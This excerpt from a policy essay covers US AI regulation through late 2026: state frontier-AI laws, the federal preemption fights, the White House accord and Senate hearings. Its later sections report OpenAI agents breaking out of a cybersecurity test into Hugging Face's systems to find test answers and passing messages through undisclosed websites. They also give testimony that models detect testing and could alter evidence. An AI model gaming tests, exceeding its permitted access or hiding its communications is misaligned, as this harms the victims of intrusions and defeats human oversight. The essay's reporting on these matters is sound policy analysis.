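California's SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and New York will begin enforcing the RAISE Act on January 1, 2027. New York opened registration for developers in November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Hochul also launched a research center to test advanced models independently, saying that the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word", according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The amended RAISE Act relies largely on companies' own statements, so the center could be an important addition if the labs give it access to their models.

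In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. As of February 2026, the task force created for this purpose had not publicly targeted any particular law, according to Mintz (2026).

The summer's break-ins did more than the polls to revive the provisions California had dropped. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws setting standards for independent audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). That month he also ordered a panel of experts to consider an emergency shutoff for AI, an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

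In a November report, the panel recommended mandatory independent audits, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for most incident reports, and a way for the state to shut down AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public and failed to put proper safeguards in place.

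In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 73 percent of respondents supported requiring an emergency shutdown capability. Newsom vetoed a bill with that requirement later that year. He now supports the idea, but his term ends in January 2027, so any bill based on the panel's advice will need his successor's signature.

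## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can preempt (override) California's and New York's laws on frontier labs because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. It can set minimum requirements and let states add to them, or it can bar states from requiring more. In 2025 House Republicans proposed the more unusual step of banning state AI rules without creating federal rules to replace them.

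### The moratorium in the budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. It also barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decisions. The Markup (2025) reported that lawmakers in 45 states had taken up nearly 600 AI bills that year. Guthrie said the country had to resolve this patchwork.

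The idea probably came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" that would limit new AI rules, including federal ones, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. A few days before Guthrie released his text, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Sam Altman and three other executives at a hearing whether they would support such a period for the states. Altman wasn't sure what the term meant, but said that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. The others agreed. Two years earlier Altman had suggested to the Senate that an agency license powerful AI systems. He now said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *A Live Look at the Senate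 AI Hearing*.

The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI, Meta and Google had argued that state rules would hamstring the technology (Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill*, 2025). But in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt an instrument.

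Supporters put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike anything in a reconciliation bill that is not mainly about the budget. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, therefore argued in committee that the moratorium would "safeguard" the $500 million, as Inside Global Tech explains. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium more directly to federal spending. His version let states keep regulating AI, but those that did would lose access to additional money from a federal broadband program. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted that this was a budget matter.

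The House had already passed its version on May 22 by 215 to 214, a margin that one switched vote would have reversed. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium repeated the industry's complaint that separate state laws are costly to follow and let the strictest state set the rules for the rest. Obernolte asked his colleagues to imagine a federal agency trying to work with "50 different states going 50 different directions", and said Congress was asking private companies to do the same (Washington Examiner, *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted*). Google can hire lawyers for fifty statutes, but a startup may not be able to, so differing state laws can protect the companies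 that critics most want to restrain.

Supporters also say Congress is the right body to decide because voters in every state elect it. The national government knows far more than any state legislature about biological and nuclear weapons, and only it can negotiate with China. Many supporters add that the United States is in a race with China and must not let the states slow its companies down.

Thierer also argued that companies would still have to obey existing laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices during a pause on state AI laws. Some Democrats found parts of this persuasive. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a broad AI law the year before, supported a moratorium but preferred that it last two to four years.

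Cruz's favorite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which he credited with helping to launch electronic commerce. Its moratorium initially lasted three years, not ten as he said, and Congress kept renewing it until making it permanent in 2016. This history helps opponents at least as much as it helps Cruz, since it shows how a temporary ban on state action can become permanent. The act also stopped states from collecting certain taxes, a much smaller restriction than stopping them from protecting people against a dangerous product.

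There is a good argument for national rules, but the 2025 text did not contain any. Mowshowitz complained that Congress was offering "literally nothing" in exchange for the states' powers. Obernolte partly conceded this when he told the committee that "Congress needs to get its act together" and that nobody wanted the moratorium to run for ten years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, answered that lawmakers had already stalled on social media for a decade. Existing law doesn't fill the gap for frontier AI either, because most of it compensates people after they are hurt rather than requiring labs to disclose risks beforehand.

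### Polls on the moratorium

Two organizations that opposed the moratorium commissioned polls on it. One was the child-safety group Common Sense Media, for which Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters from May 20 to 22. Fifty-nine percent opposed putting the ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, and Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. Seventy-three percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

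On June 18, YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Fifty-five percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were not sure, according to *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Opponents outnumbered supporters among Trump voters and in every age group.

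YouGov's question is short and fairly neutral, but it leaves out the supporters' reasons, and the word "block" may have lowered support. Californians in Rosenblatt's 2024 survey preferred federal to state AI policy by two to one, so a question about "one national standard" would probably have produced a result more favorable to the industry. Echelon's most lopsided result was the 81 percent who agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". It deserves little weight because the wording strongly encourages agreement.

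None of this makes it likely that a majority wanted the moratorium, but neither poll measured how much people cared. The institute says Americans did not know about the provision when the House passed it.

### The 99 to 1 vote

People who seldom work together opposed the measure in the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and state legislators from all 50 states objected, according to Inside Privacy. Common Sense Media led a coalition of 77 organizations against it. The Markup reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it.

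Senator Marsha Blackburn mattered most. She is a Republican from Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws on subjects such as child safety, but she abandoned it during an all-night session on the budget bill. In a statement quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said that the compromise could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before stopping states from passing theirs.

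Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. The only no vote came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again.

The tally greatly overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and once those four had decided, the other 49 had nothing to gain by voting on the losing side. Republican leaders also needed nearly every vote for the budget bill as a whole, which passed the Senate by 51 to 50 a few hours later. The bill then had to return to the House, where Greene had threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate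 votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

### How much public opinion mattered

The public presumably disliked the moratorium about as much in May, when the House passed it, as in July, when the Senate removed it, so public opinion can't explain the different outcomes. But the moratorium got more attention in the Senate. House members voted on a huge bill that some of them had not read closely, while senators voted on the moratorium by itself, after six weeks of calls from governors and child-safety groups. This fits Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are paying attention.

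Several opponents would have objected regardless of the polls. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose powers. Some Republican senators valued laws their states had already passed, and some worried about putting popular internet grants at risk, as Axios (2025) reported. Cruz had tied the ban to broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, and this gave senators from rural states another reason to oppose it. He blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of his deal with Blackburn. That description seems right, though it could also apply to the companies that wanted the moratorium.

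The opponents also had the easier task, since they only had to preserve the status quo, which Gilens and Page found has a large advantage. In the YouGov poll, 67 percent of high-income voters opposed the moratorium, compared with 56 percent of middle-income voters, so the vote was not a defeat of the wealthy by ordinary voters. It does show that several of the country's richest companies, even with the White House's help, could lose once an issue became visible and other organized groups opposed them.

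Based on the evidence, I think that those groups and federalism deserve most of the credit, and that public opinion made it safe for Republicans to side with the groups.

Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The senators were hardly thinking about superintelligence, and no state law on frontier labs was yet in force for them to defend. But striking the moratorium left California free to enact SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the vote.

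### The defense bill and the December 2025 order

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump urged Congress to do so or to pass a separate law, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that when YouGov polled voters again, 57 percent opposed adding preemption to the defense bill and 19 percent favored it. The result was almost the same in June. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out.

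Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws on the list, and requested a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would not override state child-safety laws.

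A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Shortly before the order, Congress had twice declined to pass a statute overriding state AI laws. A year later, the order has not overturned SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The administration had more direct influence over Republican legislators. In early 2026 it sent Utah lawmakers a one-sentence memo opposing HB 286 and calling it "unfixable". The bill would have made frontier companies publish plans for reducing harms to children and the public. The Institute for Family Studies accused the White House of breaking its promise on child safety. The White House could reply that its child-safety exemption never applied to the whole bill, but the memo left little room to negotiate over the rest.

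### Preemption as part of a bargain

By mid-2026 supporters of preemption had started to offer federal rules in return. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It applied to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The 2025 coalition had mostly defended laws on how people use AI, such as those on deepfakes and chatbots for children. Preempting only development laws would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act but give many members of that coalition less reason to oppose it.

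The most serious attempt came in the Senate, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks that went well beyond anything the states had enacted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's terms, drawing on a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

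This could be a good trade for someone worried mainly about superintelligence, since a federal power to stop a release is worth more than a state's power to fine a company $1 million. Its value would depend on who judged the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. If the bill preempted state laws but created only a weak testing system, the public would have less protection than before.

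The senators never published a text, and by September 29 their talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Eight days later, Cantwell released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

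Preemption has lost ground since then. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, sets minimum federal standards. None of the three main frontier bills under consideration in early December would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". However, leaving out preemption removes what the industry and many Republicans wanted from a deal, and only one of the three bills has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will take over Congress in January, but Republicans could still use a Senate filibuster to demand that preemption be restored.

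### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's position on AI risk shifted during the autumn of 2026, though less than his tone did. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's lab xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

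On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The change matters for laws and polls on the subject because the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban on something that does not exist yet, while the federal government now uses almost the same word for chatbots.

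The president announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents and began planning a reporting system. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

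In early December the force gave the accord its first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
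| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The accord's external audits go further than SB 53. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a date breaks no law, although Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards. This is close to what critics of the Senate talks feared.

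Trump's later remarks were mixed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails are rules a company agrees to and regulation is imposed by a legislature. The break-ins, the approaching election and his poor ratings on AI may all have pushed him toward the accord, but he has not yet accepted mandatory rules for labs.

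## Warnings from lab employees and the hearings that took them up

Much of what Congress has heard about the labs' plans came from people who helped carry them out. The committee chair chooses most of a hearing's witnesses, so what senators learned depended a good deal on who chaired it. Four Senate hearings between 2023 and 2026 show how much the testimony could vary.

### July 2023: a lab founder before Blumenthal's subcommittee

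Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In May 2023, he heard Sam Altman propose licensing. On July 25, he called three more witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that Blumenthal began with his constituents' fears about AI. The word he kept hearing, in Connecticut and elsewhere, was "scary". He would tell people about cures and cleaner energy, but the image of a machine out of control held their attention. This was one senator's summary of his own conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common the fear was. It does show public opinion reaching a lawmaker without a pollster, much as Kingdon described.

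Blumenthal wanted a new agency, licensing for companies doing high-risk AI development, and outside testing. He praised the voluntary commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

Amodei's written testimony covered the long-term risk that autonomous models might threaten humanity. In his opening statement, he focused on a nearer danger, that AI could help far more people misuse biology. That was a reasonable choice for someone who wanted a law soon, and Blumenthal raised the risk of extinction himself.

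Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, worried more about who would own the technology. He described a world in which one, two or three corporations were "basically governments unto themselves". He also doubted that the Senate would do anything, since it had talked about social media for years without bringing meaningful legislation to the floor.

That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law centered on licensing. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, meanwhile held nine closed-door forums on AI. His working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

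### September 2024: the people who had left

Former OpenAI employees became freer to speak during 2024. The company's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticized it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the terms in May after journalists reported them. The same month, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns.

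Blumenthal's subcommittee took up the subject on September 17, 2024, in a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. No current executive testified. Hawley welcomed the witnesses as people without "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

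Toner told the senators that the "biggest disconnect" between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). She said people outside the companies, including policymakers, tended to treat talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic it was a serious goal. Many employees thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it might take one to three. Many of them also believed that success could, at worst, lead to human extinction.

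She then restated the industry's argument that the science was too young for regulation. In her version, the companies were admitting that they could not tell when their systems would become smarter than people or how to make them safe, while asking everyone to trust decisions driven by profit and competition. She proposed six measures:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
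- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- outside audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical experts in government
- clearer liability for harm

Saunders testified that, for long periods, security gaps at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. OpenAI's team responsible for controlling AGI no longer existed, and Saunders had resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own.

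He also made the argument from consent, more than a year before the Statement on Superintelligence. He told the subcommittee that if an organization builds technology that puts everyone at significant risk, "the public must be involved in deciding how to avoid or minimize" that risk. His statement supports giving the public a say in how to reduce the danger, but does not address whether the public may refuse the project.

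Former insiders are not a fair sample of a company's staff. Toner had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Saunders had quit in protest. But Toner's main point did not depend on her view of Altman. Lab leaders have since described their plans openly, and the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues also found that many Americans were unaware of those plans.

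The framework did not become law after the hearing. Blumenthal was still calling it a draft, and his party lost control of the Senate that November. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the new Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill on one of Toner's measures, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

### May 2025: the executives return

On May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz convened a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where he raised the idea of a pause on state AI laws. His witnesses were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four ran companies that sold AI or the equipment for it, and none of the people who had warned Blumenthal's subcommittee was on the panel.

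Cruz asked the country to choose between the freedom that had built the internet and the "command and control policies of Europe". He distrusted even voluntary guidance, calling documents that both industry and regulators had approved "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, wanted federal technical standards but, like Cruz, spoke of winning.

The executives asked for more infrastructure, trained workers and foreign customers. Smith told senators that the race with China would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. Altman set aside his prepared remarks to describe learning to program in his attic in St. Louis, and said more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. When a senator asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful,"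 according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

Cruz also came close to claiming public consent, arguing that AI had been a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and that Americans had wanted senators to favor innovation and adoption. Polls provide little support for this claim. Few candidates had campaigned on AI, so it is hard to interpret the result as a mandate in either direction.

The proposed moratorium on state laws followed within days. According to BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, the first bill in his AI plan, in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

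By the following spring, some House members sounded more anxious than the Commerce Committee had. At a subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties raised worries ranging from sexual deepfakes to military AI that might refuse orders on moral grounds, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). But the official framing had changed little. In early June, a House cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and its parent committee summarized the testimony as showing "the need for US leadership" (House Homeland Security Committee, *ICYMI*, 2026).

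### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models. About 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in the test took part in the breach.

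Before the breach, witnesses who warned of losing control of AI could only describe laboratory tests or the future. The breach gave lawmakers a real incident to ask about, with a victim, a date and a company that had admitted what happened. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his office the next week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

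Still, seven weeks passed between the disclosure and the first formal Senate inquiry. The August recess probably caused part of the delay. In the meantime, the labs' employees made two public appeals.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement on July 28. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), the statement had 1,134 signatures at first and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon.

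In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on tools, in both technology and governance, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They argued that the world lacks such tools and might need "the option to buy time".

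The signers asked for the means to slow down AI development. They did not ask any company to pause, and they proposed no date, threshold or law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some coverage missed this. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, described them as urging the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. A voter who read only that headline would think lab staff had endorsed the slowdown that most poll respondents want.

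Company leaders signed the request, including Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But the signatories were employees, their comments were personal, and the statement did not commit any of the companies to anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for Washington.

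The signers mentioned "society at large" among those who may need more time, but they did not propose consulting the public. Whoever held the tools could use them to carry out a democratic decision to slow down, or could leave them unused despite that decision.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

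Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply was in some ways more damaging than the resignation, because his job is to work on the problem.

Some skeptics regard such warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and the suspicion doesn't fit his case well. He was leaving his employer and accused it of recklessness, and within a day Senator Bernie Sanders had cited him in support of a ban on superintelligence. The suspicion is more plausible for executives who speak vaguely of enormous power while their companies prepare to sell shares, as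 both companies were doing.

One House Democrat told Solender, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Several others wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

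None of it produced a law before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation and members could not agree on what to pass. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that by late September the only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a "relatively toothless" one on household electricity costs. That measure may have been further along because voters already complain about their electricity bills.

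### A Senate inquiry and a private briefing

Two days after Coxon's posts, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. It was the Senate's main inquiry into rogue AI, though the Homeland Security subcommittee he now chaired was responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In a letter to Altman, he asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline for answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

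Hawley focused mostly on what OpenAI's managers had known. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorized message boards. He alleged that in early July its leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing", which he called reckless. If his account is accurate, the company continued despite warnings, which matters more for regulation than the break-in itself. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

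On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. ABC News attributed the senators' interest partly to Coxon. Other events that week may also have contributed, since Congress had just returned and six research groups had reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more undisclosed websites. Coxon's posts may have influenced when the senators acted more than why they were concerned.

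Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was among the speakers, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). By contrast, the guests at Schumer's first closed forum in 2023 included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

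A closed session lets a senator ask a basic question without appearing in a video clip. But it weakens public consent, because voters can't learn what their representatives heard and so can't judge whether they acted on it.

### September 30, 2026: Hawley's hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its public hearing, "Rogue AI", on September 30. He had invited Altman, who declined. The witnesses were Kokotajlo, who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project; Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI models can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; the law professor Paul Ohm; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the session.

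Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing toward superintelligence and intend to get there by automating AI research. He said that people at these companies now act like managers of AI employees. After automation, they would be more like a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs, and would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Hobbhahn thought that fully automated researchers could arrive within two years.

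Kokotajlo expected misbehavior to become harder to catch. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is getting less informative, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to alter the evidence. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before humans could no longer clearly read what AI systems communicated, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English.

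Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that the labs devote to AI research and development from around half to, say, 10 percent. This would slow automation and free capacity for safety work and for customers, who might pay less. Deciding what counts as research would be difficult, because a company that trains a better model for its customers also advances the frontier.

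Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the witnesses. Ohm thought existing negligence and product-liability law might cover some cases, but that courts would take a long time to sort them out. He also thought criminal statutes that require human intent were a poor fit for autonomous agents. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody was careless, when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Large enough damages could make companies more careful, but they would not help much with the outcome Kokotajlo feared, because courts award them after the harm.

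Senators then disagreed about China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was sure that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego found it strange to suppose that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. His argument is a good reason to expect Beijing to want controllable AI, but a weaker reason to expect it to build AI more slowly.

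*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Hawley called for product-liability standards for AI developers after the hearing. The broader Senate talks on catastrophic risk had already stalled, and senators left to campaign. A day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California. The nonprofit sought a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

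### Why worried employees keep building

Hubinger works at Anthropic even though he thinks there is a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers in general continue their work because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, according to Common Dreams. Leo Gao of OpenAI similarly wrote, beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

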